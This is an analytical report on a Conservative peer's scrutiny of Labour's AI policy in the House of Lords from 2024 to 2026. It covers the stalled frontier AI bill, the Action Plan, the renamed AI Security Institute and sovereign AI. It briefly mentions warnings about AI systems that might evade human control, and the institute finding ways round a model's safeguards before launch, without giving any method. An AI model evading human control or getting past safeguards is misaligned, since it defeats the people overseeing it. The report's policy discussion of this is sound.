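# Viscount Camrose's opposition scrutiny of Labour's AI policy in the House of Lords

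## Viscount Camrose, his post and the policies he was scrutinising

Jonathan Berry, 5th Viscount Camrose, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He was the country's first minister for artificial intelligence, from March 2023 until the Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024. His party, now in opposition, then made him a shadow minister for the department he had just left, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A shadow minister's role is to question and respond to a department's ministers. He told Rembold in *Regulating AI in the UK*, a profile for Carnegie Mellon University, that he used to answer the questions and "now I get to ask them".

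Viscount Camrose's questions about AI focused mainly on four Labour policies: a promised law on the most powerful AI models, a plan for economic growth through AI, the renaming of the state's AI testing body, and a data bill that led to a dispute over copyright. He had dealt with many of the same issues in office, so knowing his record helps in understanding his criticism of Labour.

### Career and current post

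Camrose came to AI from business, having spent more than 20 years helping large companies, including Pfizer, BP and Shell, reorganise and adopt new technology. He took a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon in 2000. He told Rembold that he was much more interested in what people can do with a technology than in how it works, and the AI policy he later defended also emphasised uses.

He inherited his title in 2016, but since 1999 the Lords had kept only 92 places for hereditary peers and filled vacancies through by-elections. Camrose won one and took his seat on 6 April 2022. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, later made him a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest of the three ministerial ranks, and he served from 7 March 2023 to 5 July 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*. *Peer appointed as IP Minister*, a notice from the trade mark attorneys' institute CITMA, lists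 his brief as AI, intellectual property and cyber security, together with all of DSIT's business in the Lords. He therefore spoke for the department in the Lords, but as a junior minister under a secretary of state who sat in the Commons, and he gave peers the Government's position whether or not he agreed with it.

Camrose held the shadow post from 1 September 2024 until 29 April 2026, when he lost his seat under the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026, which removed the remaining hereditary members. The Government named him among the Conservative nominees in *Political Peerages May 2026* (2026), and on 12 June he received a life peerage, which cannot pass to an heir. He still sits under the name Viscount Camrose. He was speaking again by 16 June, according to the dates in Westminster Brief's *Viscount Camrose*, an archive of parliamentary sessions.

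His post since then is harder to establish. UK Parliament lists the shadow post as ending on the day he lost his seat. Yet *Citations for peerages May 26* (2026), which gives short biographies of the nominees, still describes him as the shadow minister, and other lists of the Conservative front bench show him in the post until 22 July 2026, the week in which peers were questioning the new Burnham government about its abolition of DSIT. Several Conservatives who lost their seats on the same day have a recorded reappointment date in June. Camrose has no recorded reappointment date, though he spoke regularly on technology in June and July.

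He was also still working on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in September. Westminster Brief records him speaking in committee on the 1st and the 7th, and UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, an amendment paper for the committee, includes a new clause proposed by him and Lord Markham, who had shared the science and technology brief with him. But there was no longer a department to shadow. The Conservative Party's *Conservatives announce new Shadow Cabinet* (2026), published on 7 September, lists no separate science and technology post, and ten days later Lord Moynihan took on a Lords brief covering two of the departments that had inherited DSIT's work. Most likely, Camrose finished his work on a bill he already knew and is now a Conservative life peer with no front-bench portfolio. His speeches up to April 2026 certainly carry his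 party's authority, and those of June and July probably do, but it is less clear whether later ones do.

### The position he brought from office

Camrose arrived at DSIT in the month the Government published its AI White Paper, a formal statement of policy. The drafting predated him, but defending it in the Lords became a large part of his job. The White Paper created no AI regulator and no general AI law. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications, were to apply five principles to AI within the fields they already covered:

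- safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks;
- appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants;
- fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes;
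- accountability and governance: organisations should oversee their AI systems, with clear lines of responsibility;
- contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful AI decision or outcome.

None of this had statutory force, though Camrose later tried, in opposition, to write the five principles into the data bill. The case for using existing regulators was that AI is used in fields with little else in common. He told Rembold that whoever regulates finance or healthcare should continue to do so when those fields adopt AI, with perhaps "a little bit of coordination at the center". He thought the prescriptive rules that Europe and other jurisdictions were developing would fail because the technology moved too fast.

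He gave his fullest defence of the approach on 22 March 2024, in a debate on a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of his own party, had introduced to regulate AI by statute. Such bills come from members outside the government and seldom become law. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces the debate from Hansard, the official record. Holmes wanted a new AI authority. Camrose preferred a unit inside DSIT, without statutory powers, that would watch for risks across the economy and coordinate the regulators, though he allowed that it might later move out of central government. Holmes also wanted companies to appoint AI-responsible officers, but Camrose thought it was too soon to require this of even the most advanced developers. He resisted compulsory labelling of AI-generated material too, because no labelling technology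 had yet proved workable at scale.

Camrose told peers that every country would need to legislate once the risks from the most capable systems were better understood. He argued that a law passed before then could miss the real dangers, burden harmless uses or go out of date. He gave no test for when the risks would be understood well enough. He also expected to put regulators under a legal duty to have "due regard" to the five principles, after a trial period without one. When the bill came back on 10 May 2024, Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, challenged the delay, saying that the European Union had set out its position and Britain seemed to be losing momentum. Camrose disagreed, answering that it was better to wait and legislate for specific risks than to pass a blanket law.

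He was more candid in his evidence to a Lords inquiry on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), taken on 28 November, the chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, put it to him that the Government had started the year talking about opportunity and ended it putting safety first. He first called this a false choice, since people would not adopt AI they could not trust. When pressed again, he acknowledged the shift. He said that the White Paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps favoured innovation at the expense of safety, and that much of the Government's effort since then had gone into the new AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park.

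He told the committee that ministers had "no philosophical objection" to legislation. He argued that no country yet had the evidence on which to base a law for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and that Britain was paying to gather it. He suspected that binding requirements would inevitably come, but gave no date. In the meantime the Government relied on voluntary agreements under which the largest laboratories let it evaluate their models. The Bishop of Leeds asked what would happen if a company refused to follow the Government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that the company might be breaking an existing rule, and that if it was not, that would be evidence of a need to regulate quickly. This was the weakest part of his case, because the only thing the Government could fall back on if the voluntary scheme failed was a law with no timetable.

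He took a similar line on copyright. AI developers train their models on huge quantities of text, images and music, often without the owners' permission. Camrose told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that copying a protected work generally infringes copyright unless the owner agrees or the law makes an exception, but he would not commit the Government to a formal statement of how the law applied to AI training. He wanted the AI and creative industries to agree a voluntary code, and feared that strict British rules would send developers abroad to train their models. He accepted that ministers might have to legislate if the talks failed, and was willing to consider transparency rules that would let owners check whether a developer had used their work. The talks failed early in 2024, and the Conservatives left office without legislating, so Labour inherited the dispute.

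On AI regulation more broadly, Camrose told Rembold he had the impression that the new government was "very much on the same page". He was partly right, since Labour kept the sector regulators and both parties expected binding rules for a small number of powerful developers. They differed on timing, because Labour had promised to act immediately.

### The four Labour policies

Labour promised a frontier AI bill that would place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Lord Leong, speaking for Labour in the May 2024 debate on the Holmes bill, told peers that a Labour government would "urgently introduce binding regulation", and the party made a similar pledge in its election manifesto. Once in office, ministers repeatedly delayed the bill.

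The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, which the Government published with its response on 13 January 2025. Their subjects include computing power, data centres, skills, public datasets and the use of AI in public services. Because the plan is a programme of spending and administration, peers could question ministers about it but could not amend it.

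The AI Security Institute is the government body that tests advanced AI models. The government Camrose served in set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. He told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that it had three purposes: evaluating frontier systems, carrying out and encouraging safety research, and exchanging information at home and abroad. Labour renamed it in February 2025.

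The Data (Use and Access) Bill of 2024–25 covered how organisations hold, share and use data, from digital identity checks to data protection. AI was not its main subject, but peers tried to amend it to make AI developers respect copyright and disclose their training data. This gave the Lords a rare chance to vote on laws for AI companies.

### What a question, a speech and a vote can show

The Lords has no regular session on AI. When Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked in October 2026 whether it might try one, Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede replied that there were no such plans and that existing procedures were flexible enough (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Peers can ask oral and written questions, ask private notice questions on urgent matters, and respond to ministerial statements. The Government may also repeat in the Lords its answer to an urgent question from the Commons.

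An oral question is a short exchange in the chamber, in which peers other than the one who tabled it usually get one question each. It puts a minister under pressure but commits the questioner's party to almost nothing. Camrose had faced such questions as a minister. On 14 November 2023, Labour's Lord Bassam of Brighton asked him whether Britain would follow the American president's executive order on AI with provisions of its own (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The question drew attention to a gap in Conservative policy, but it did not bind Labour to copy any part of the order. Camrose's questions to Labour need to be read with the same caution, because a shadow minister can ask about a bill's progress without wanting the bill.

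A speech from the front bench is firmer evidence of a party's view, because ministers and their official opposition counterparts sit there and speak for their parties. A peer who tells the House what "these Benches" think is speaking for the party. When a minister makes a statement, the shadow minister replies at more length than a question allows, and can welcome some parts of a policy and object to others. But a party can praise or condemn a policy in a speech without working out an alternative.

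Amendments are the closest guide to what a party would put into law, because they have to specify the wording. How strongly they commit the party depends on the stage of the bill. At committee stage, where peers go through a bill clause by clause, they table many amendments only to make a minister explain something, and then withdraw them. Some bills have this stage in Grand Committee, which sits outside the main chamber and holds no votes. An amendment that a front-bencher takes to a vote at the later report stage is a much stronger commitment.

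Peers call a recorded vote a division, and vote "Content" for yes or "Not Content" for no. Whether a "Content" vote supports the Government depends on the question. If the question is whether to add an opposition amendment, "Content" is a vote against the Government's wishes. In ping-pong, a bill passes between the Commons and the Lords until both agree on one text. At that stage a minister may ask peers to accept the Commons' rejection of their amendment, and a "Content" vote then supports the Government.

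Camrose's votes are better evidence of his party's position than of his private opinions. While he was a minister, Parallel Parliament's *Viscount Camrose* recorded 220 votes by him in that Parliament, none against the Conservative majority, and shadow ministers also normally vote with their party. The Lords has no procedure for recording a deliberate abstention, according to the notes to his voting record on UK Parliament's *Viscount Camrose*, so a missing vote could mean either that he chose not to vote or that he was away.

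## Questions to ministers about the delayed frontier AI bill

The King's Speech of July 2024, in which the new Labour government set out its planned laws, said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models, but it named no AI bill. Over the next two years Camrose argued to ministers that rules on AI development would work only if they were global, and pressed them over Labour's failure to explain what its promised law would do. These points were in tension, because a minister who accepted the first would have less reason to produce a British bill. By December 2026 the government was using much the same argument about global rules to explain why it had not introduced one.

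### International rules and the offshoring argument

On 15 October 2024, six weeks into his shadow post, Camrose asked what the Government was doing to co-ordinate the many international bodies working on AI safety. Peers were discussing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the Hansard extracts in Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2024), Camrose named the UN, the G7 and the G20 among others, and argued that these bodies would succeed only if they were well co-ordinated. Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister, said that the Government was in active discussion with all of them, but he described no step towards co-ordinating them. He also said that ministers were considering an AI Act that would cover only the few companies "at the very forefront of AI".

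Two days later, Camrose argued that because the supply chain for advanced AI is global, developers can easily move their work out of any country whose rules they would rather not follow. He said rules on developing AI, as distinct from using it, would therefore have to be global, and asked how the Government's plans reflected this. Rules on use apply where the user is, so a British bank must obey British lending law wherever its software comes from, but a company may train and test the underlying model in another country.

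Vallance agreed that regulation would be global and said it needed "some degree of interoperability", meaning that different countries' rules should fit together. He believed the United States was developing rules similar to Britain's, and he promised to work out over the following months where British and European rules could fit together. This aim was more modest than Camrose's, since it would let each country keep its own law and do nothing about countries that had none. The reply was soon out of date, as President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. A year later, the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Jones told the House that America would not regulate AI development while Trump was in office (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

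Camrose's remedy was international standards, which he told peers on 31 October 2024 would be one of the few "silver bullets" in technology regulation. Elsewhere in the parliamentary record, he said they were "either internationally observed and accepted or pointless" and offered his party's help in developing them. But companies can ignore a standard unless a law or a customer requires it, so standards alone would not deal with a developer that refused to co-operate.

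The offshoring argument is only partly right. Few of the leading developers are in Britain, although Google DeepMind is based in London. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) notes that the country depends on American and Chinese models. But a government can regulate foreign developers that sell their products in its country. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers companies that put models on the European market, wherever they train them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business and science committee, also thinks Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

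In October 2026, Labour ministers tried to gain powers over AI developers abroad through an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, who opposed it, wrote that it would let the Government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a narrower purpose: to learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

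A developer that dislikes a country's rules can also keep its product out of that country without moving any of its operations. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU had a law on general-purpose models and Britain did not, so the gap of four percentage points gives a rough idea of the effect such a law might have on releases. It may overstate that effect, because the EU's other digital laws could also have caused delays.

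Camrose's argument is strongest for models that are never sold. Britain cannot use access to its market to control a system that a company trains abroad and uses only on its own premises. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists controls on training and internal deployment among ten gaps in current arrangements. Britain would need help from the country where the developer works to close that gap. But it could still require safety tests before a company sold a model to British customers, so Camrose went too far in saying that all rules on development had to be global.

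### Asking whether there was a plan

The most direct exchange about the bill took place on 10 February 2025, while governments were meeting at an AI summit in Paris. Lord Holmes asked what AI legislation ministers planned for that year. Camrose then said that Labour had promised an AI bill in opposition and in government but "continues to say very little about what it will do" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said the uncertainty was creating real difficulties for AI labs and their customers, copyright holders and civil society groups. He added that everyone needed more confidence about the bill's scope, timing and intentions, and asked Vallance for reassurance that "there is actually a plan".

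Vallance accepted that the matter was urgent. He said that the Government remained committed to legislation, was "continuing to refine the proposals" and would engage extensively "in due course", but he gave no timetable. Lord Patel, an independent crossbench peer, then asked which areas existing regulators did not cover. Vallance replied that the control of frontier models was unregulated, and that ministers wanted to consult and then legislate there. The Government had therefore identified which companies it wanted to regulate, but had not explained what they would have to do.

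Camrose did not name a lab or customer that had put off a decision because of the delay. The harm is plausible for the largest developers, since a company that does not know whether Britain will require tests before release cannot plan for them. It is less plausible for the other groups he mentioned, because a bill confined to a few frontier companies would have placed no duties on most of their customers, and copyright holders were waiting for the result of a separate consultation. Lord Ranger of Northwood, another Conservative, told Vallance that small British AI companies felt that talk of regulation and safety was drawing attention away from their successes.

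By 21 July 2025 ministers were preparing a consultation, and Holmes asked when it would appear. Vallance said that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this" (Parallel Parliament (2025)). Camrose said that more than 150 major European businesses had written to the European Commission on 3 July asking for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act, which they criticised as rigid, complex and a threat to competitiveness. He asked what the Government thought of this, and whether it was still as keen on close alignment with the EU as Labour had been in opposition.

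Vallance answered that Britain had taken "a rather different approach", relying largely on existing regulators, and that the EU itself wanted to change parts of its Act. He did not say whether alignment was still an aim. In February he had described a law on frontier models. Now, five months after Camrose asked for clarity about the bill's scope, he said the Government was considering a broader bill, "looking at an AI Bill that would go across".

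On the morning of 3 September 2025, Camrose saw research placing Britons among the populations most nervous about AI. That day he asked Vallance what had caused the loss of confidence and what the Government would do about it. In Parallel Parliament's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025), Vallance called the concern a very real issue, but said he worried that people did not talk enough about AI's benefits and promised to get that message out. Neither man mentioned legislation, though Camrose had argued as a minister that people would not adopt AI they could not trust. He could have asked whether the lack of a safety law had contributed to the loss of confidence.

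### Superintelligence

In January 2026 peers held several debates on superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would surpass human abilities. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened one in Grand Committee on 8 January, after the head of MI5 had warned of AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax wanted Britain to prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil and to seek an international ban. Camrose spoke last before the minister and did not take up either proposal. He set out what "we consider to be" three requirements for keeping frontier AI safe and controllable (Parallel Parliament (2026)):

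- **A shared definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).** The term usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, but Camrose said that governments, companies and researchers used it for very different things. The House of Lords Library had needed to include a definition in its notes for the debate. Without an internationally accepted one, he argued, regulation would always lag behind what AI could do.
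- **A global approach.** The hardware, software, data, finance, energy and skills behind any significant AI system are spread across the world, so he thought that national approaches alone would fail.
- **"Dynamic alignment" of AI with human goals.** He acknowledged that nobody yet knew what this meant in practice, how to turn it into technical rules or how to enforce them.

A government can legislate without an agreed meaning of AGI. The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model as one test of whether stricter duties apply. Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, told peers on 3 February that California had set up a mechanism for frontier developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

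The spread of the supply chain also helps regulators, because any country that provides parts or sites on which AI development depends has some power over it. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative speaking in the same debate as Camrose, pointed out that the most advanced systems need chips that manufacturers can make only with a small number of specialised machines. Companies then install the chips in huge data centres, some of them in Britain.

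Lord Leong, replying for the Government, listed Britain's work with the G7, the OECD and the UN, and hoped this would reassure Camrose. He described a fund of up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable, but did not take up the request for a shared definition. Camrose had not mentioned the bill, but Lord Colgrain, a fellow Conservative, complained that the Government had "stalled". At the end of the debate, Leong said he personally thought it would be "very difficult" to write one AI bill to cover everything. Six months earlier, Vallance had told peers that ministers were looking at a broad bill.

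Camrose returned to the international argument on 26 January. Parallel Parliament's *superintelligent ai* (2026) records him telling the House that developers could work "in effect, anywhere", so regulation of superintelligence would have to be global. He asked whether Britain was making full use of its power to convene governments and companies, as it had at Bletchley Park, and whether the political uncertainty of the previous weekend might weaken that power. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior technology minister, cited trade deals and Britain's role in co-ordinating an international network on AI testing, but did not address the political uncertainty.

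This time the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked about the bill, saying that 18 months after Labour's manifesto there was still no consultation or draft. Lloyd promised to keep peers updated "should and when" ministers brought forward a consultation ahead of "any potential legislation", so even the consultation was now in doubt.

Lord Markham spoke for the Conservatives in a third debate, on 29 January. Camrose had said that national rules would not work. Markham went further, saying that a one-sided moratorium would be dangerous because North Korea or al-Qaeda could carry on in secret and develop the technology first. He favoured heavy investment in testing, and research into "kill switches" that Britain could offer to other countries. Neither man explained what Britain should do if other countries would not agree to common rules.

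### From a promised bill to international principles

Ministers said in 2024 that they would consult shortly, and later hoped to do so by the end of 2025. On 17 November 2025 the minister answering could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In February 2026 Leong said only that the Government would "legislate where necessary". In a debate on 4 June, one peer contrasted this hesitation with ministers' readiness to pass a cyber security law covering many sectors (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

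Camrose next asked about the regulators that ministers were relying on in place of a bill. Westminster Brief's copy of the UK Parliament exchange of 16 July 2026 omits speakers' names, but the question is almost certainly his, because the archive's index lists it under Camrose and the minister addresses "the noble Viscount" in her reply. He pointed out that the cyber security bill would add to the work of regulators who already carried most of the burden of AI. He asked whether ministers planned to give them still more, whether they had the skills and resources to cope, and whether the new prime minister knew of and supported this approach. The minister said that regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees, after consultation, and could draw on technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. She did not say whether more duties were coming or what the prime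 minister thought.

The same index of UK Parliament sessions lists a question under his name on 21 July, after the Government had abolished DSIT and put an AI minister in the Cabinet. The question was whether the AI minister, the Cabinet Office or the new business and science department was now responsible for AI policy. This was still unsettled in October, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

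There was still no frontier AI bill in December 2026. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Commons Liaison Committee of select committee chairs that countries must agree on the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Burnham's government wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safeguards, and puts this ahead of a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

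The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December. Constantin reports that Reynolds rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, and said no single country could pass such a law on its own. He feared Britain might lose access to the best models. Camrose had given a similar warning in October 2024, though his concern was that developers would leave.

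### Whether he wanted a law

In February 2025 Camrose asked ministers for clarity about a frontier AI bill, which they could have given by publishing a draft or announcing that they had dropped the idea. He did not ask Labour to pass a bill in any of these exchanges, whereas Holmes was plainly asking for a law. Camrose's question about the EU suggests he would have opposed a broad, detailed law, and his international argument suggests he doubted that a national law on development could work. As a minister, he had accepted that legislation would eventually be necessary. He most likely wanted certainty about Labour's intentions and expected binding rules on development to follow an international agreement.

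An obvious objection to Camrose's questions is that his own government had not legislated either. *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026) criticises successive governments since 2016, including Camrose's, for deciding that Britain needed no specific AI law and leaving the work to regulators without the capacity to do it. Ministers did not raise this objection in these exchanges, and Camrose did not answer it. Colgrain came closest to a defence in January 2026, when he said that the Conservatives had hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the safety institute, while Labour had promised binding rules and then left companies unsure whether to prepare for heavy-handed ones.

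The criticism is fair, because Labour made a firm commitment and let it lapse. But as a minister, Camrose had given no date for the legislation he expected, which left developers with some of the same uncertainty. His question about overloaded regulators has a similar weakness, because the White Paper he defended in office had given those regulators the job of overseeing AI.

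## Responses to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the renamed AI Security Institute

Camrose supported most of Labour's plans to expand the use of AI, but he criticised the Government mainly over its ability to carry them out. He first criticised ministers for cancelling a supercomputer in their first summer in office.

### The cancelled supercomputer

Within weeks of winning the 2024 election, Labour dropped the Conservatives' promise of £800 million for an exascale computer in Edinburgh, a machine that can carry out at least a billion billion calculations a second. Parallel Parliament reproduces Camrose's response, from a debate on science and the economy on 31 October, the day after the new government's first Budget. He called the cancellation a "significant red flag to AI investors", above all because it was so sudden. He added that hiring staff now cost more, that the incentives to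 invest in technology were weaker, and that the Government was treating non-domiciled investors too aggressively.

Labour ministers said the Conservatives had promised the computer without funding it, while Camrose said that DSIT's budget had covered it in full. He did not say how many years of spending he meant. That could explain the disagreement, because a department can have enough money to start a project while its later costs depend on the Treasury. Vallance similarly called the AI Opportunities Action Plan "a fully funded programme" on 16 January 2025, then said it would have to go into a spending review (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

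In the same exchange, Vallance mainly replied that exascale and AI computing are different things. He said that two AI machines, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, would increase the country's AI computing capacity about thirtyfold once they were fully active that year. The Edinburgh computer would have some AI capability, he said, but was "not primarily about AI". Scientists use such machines mostly for simulations, such as climate models, which need very precise arithmetic, whereas training an AI model takes huge numbers of less precise calculations on specialised chips.

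This weakens Camrose's claim that the cancellation should worry AI investors in particular, but not his point about its suddenness. A company planning a data centre may well be wary of a government that abandons large projects without warning. The Conservatives had also announced both machines Vallance relied on.

Camrose named no investor whom the decision had deterred. By January Labour was claiming more than £25 billion of AI investment since the election, with another £14 billion promised that week. Promised money may not be spent, but these figures do not suggest that investors were leaving. In June 2025 the Government announced up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, largely reversing the cancellation after almost a year.

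### The Action Plan in the Lords

Peter Kyle was science secretary when the Government published the Action Plan. Kyle (2025), in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response*, listed the first steps:

- AI growth zones, where data centres would get better access to power and faster planning approval, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire;
- at least 20 times more "sovereign" computing capacity, meaning capacity for the country's own priorities, by 2030;
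- an AI energy council, chaired jointly by Kyle and the energy secretary, to advise on how to power the data centres;
- a new team to help promising British AI companies get computing power, data and staff.

Lord Markham, not Camrose, replied for the opposition when the Lords considered the plan on 16 January 2025. He welcomed the plan and said that Camrose had "kicked off" the work in government. This credit was generous, because Kyle commissioned Clifford's plan in July 2024, after Camrose had left office. The Conservatives had, however, already been investing in AI computing.

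Markham asked about speed. He had read that 4,500 of the 5,000 AI jobs the plan would create were in construction. He also complained that new university training was not due until autumn 2027, by which time it would be out of date. Vallance replied that the 2027 date applied to only one part of the work and that the first skills recommendations would come that spring.

Markham objected that ministers had replaced an £800 million commitment to a supercomputer with a promise to "start to develop the business case process". He expected this to take at least a year and a half to two years, by which time the technology would have overtaken the officials' plans. He said the supercomputer was to be at Culham, apparently confusing it with the growth zone. Lord Wallace of Saltaire, a Liberal Democrat, later correctly placed it in Edinburgh. Vallance responded by citing two other supercomputers, Dawn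 and Isambard-AI, but did not say how long the business case would take or how he might shorten it.

Markham called the energy council a quango, a public body at arm's length from ministers, and asked what powers it would have if it could not commission power stations. Vallance defended it as a way to make departments work together, one of the hardest things in government, but mentioned no powers. He also repeated the commitment to an AI bill but did not give the timetable Markham had asked for.

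Other peers mostly welcomed the plan too. Lord Clement-Jones called it "a wish list rather than a plan" at that stage, and asked where the public money would come from. Baroness Stowell supported everything except the recommendation on copyright, and asked how ministers would stop the plan from entrenching the largest companies. Vallance pointed to measures that would make it easier for start-ups to win government contracts.

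The Conservatives disagreed about whether the plan needed legislation. Lord Holmes wanted a broad AI law and a new AI authority to implement the recommendations. Lord Vaizey of Didcot, a former technology minister, replied that legislation was "the last thing we need" and asked for a central team to push the plan through Whitehall. Markham's position was closer to Vaizey's. He wanted the Government to provide skills, computing power, energy and a regulatory framework, and leave the rest to business.

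### What Camrose thought delivery required

In a Grand Committee debate on AI and the creative industries on 30 January 2025, Camrose said that "we, on these Benches, greatly welcome the AI action plan". He argued that AI could help with Britain's weak productivity by automating routine tasks and improving decisions. He also said it could end the long-standing assumption that only private companies use technology inventively, because many of the country's best datasets, especially in health, education and mapping, belong to the public sector.

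Camrose argued, as he had when he was a minister, that people would accept AI only if they trusted it, and that this meant not letting developers take other people's property, including copyrighted work. His argument implied that the growth plan's success depended partly on the copyright dispute, which Labour had not yet settled.

Two days earlier he had applied the same reasoning to the national data library, Labour's planned service for making public data more widely available. He thought much of the public's concern about it came from uncertainty, and he asked ministers how the library would work, what it would cost, what its risks and benefits were, and when they would report to the House. Vallance said they had not yet settled the library's scope and would consult on it "in due course". Camrose agreed that it was too early to legislate and left the design to the Government.

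Camrose questioned ministers most closely about delivery on 5 June 2025, after Holmes had asked what progress they had made. Vallance replied that the Government had accepted all 50 recommendations, opened applications for growth zones and held the energy council's first meeting (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Camrose welcomed a Government Digital Service report on civil servants' use of AI tools but called the improvements "tactical". He asked whether deeper change would need a "hugely ambitious digital transformation", whether ministers were being realistic about the difficulty, and how they would keep Parliament informed.

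A tool that drafts letters can save an official time without changing the rest of the job. Redesigning a benefit or a hospital service around AI is much harder, because the records may sit in old systems that cannot exchange data, and staff may need new skills and duties. Savings in staff time are therefore poor evidence that a department is ready for the larger change. Camrose had spent his business career on reorganisations of this kind. Vallance gave no figure when Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked in the same session how much money AI might save the public sector.

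Vallance accepted most of Camrose's argument, saying, "Oddly enough, I am aware of how difficult this is". He said the main obstacles were skills across the Civil Service and the compatibility of data between systems, and he expected some experiments to fail. He did not say how he would report progress to Parliament, although this was the easiest of Camrose's requests to meet and the one that would have let peers check progress on the others.

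### The renamed institute

Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other DSIT programmes.

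It is less clear how far the institute's work changed. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the team had always had these priorities. But he also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly released. The remit still covered the risk that AI systems might become dangerous without anyone misusing them. The change was therefore smaller than the new name might suggest, though Kyle had now explicitly ruled out a focus on bias.

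Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objected to the AI Security Institute's closer ties with defence. She argued that the most advanced models have security weaknesses and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that superficial testing in the name of security would clear these systems for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships, whereas Kyle described partnerships with the leading companies as the basis of the AI Security Institute's work.

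An exchange in the Lords on 16 June 2026 suggested another weakness, that the institute could find flaws in a model but had no authority to act on them. According to one peer, the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, before its launch, and the company had released it anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or block such launches. The minister did not dispute the account. She replied that the Government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and that existing regulators were best placed to manage the risks.

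Kyle's explanation reached the Lords as a written statement. Unlike an oral statement, this gives the opposition no opportunity to reply in the chamber. It is unclear what Camrose thought of the change, even given his part in the institute's early history.

### What ministers mean by sovereign AI

The team that Kyle had promised would support British AI companies became the Sovereign AI Unit. "Sovereign AI" usually means a country's ability to develop or use AI without depending on foreign companies or governments, but ministers described the aim in different ways. In November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, a minister told peers that the priority was to secure access to the best models, partly through partnerships, while backing British companies where the country was strong. On 1 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd said that the sovereign AI fund would support early-stage British start-ups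 in important parts of the industry (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

The difference mattered two weeks later, after the United States had abruptly restricted Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model. On 16 June the minister confirmed that neither was available anywhere in the world. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model, for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

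The next speaker, probably Camrose, welcomed Tarassenko's proposal and asked what the Government meant by sovereign AI. The term could mean British control of all the hardware, software and data, or something narrower, such as the national AI capability that the Tony Blair Institute had suggested. The speaker said it would be very hard to see the way forward without a definition. Westminster Brief's index lists this part of the exchange under Camrose's name, and the question resembles his request in January for a shared definition of artificial general intelligence.

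The minister answered that sovereignty meant having "leverage" by producing technologies that other countries could not do without, as well as controlling models. She named five priorities: efficient computing and chip design, new AI laboratories and models, health, scientific discovery, and ways of checking that AI is trustworthy. The Government was putting £500 million into British AI companies through the fund and £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware.

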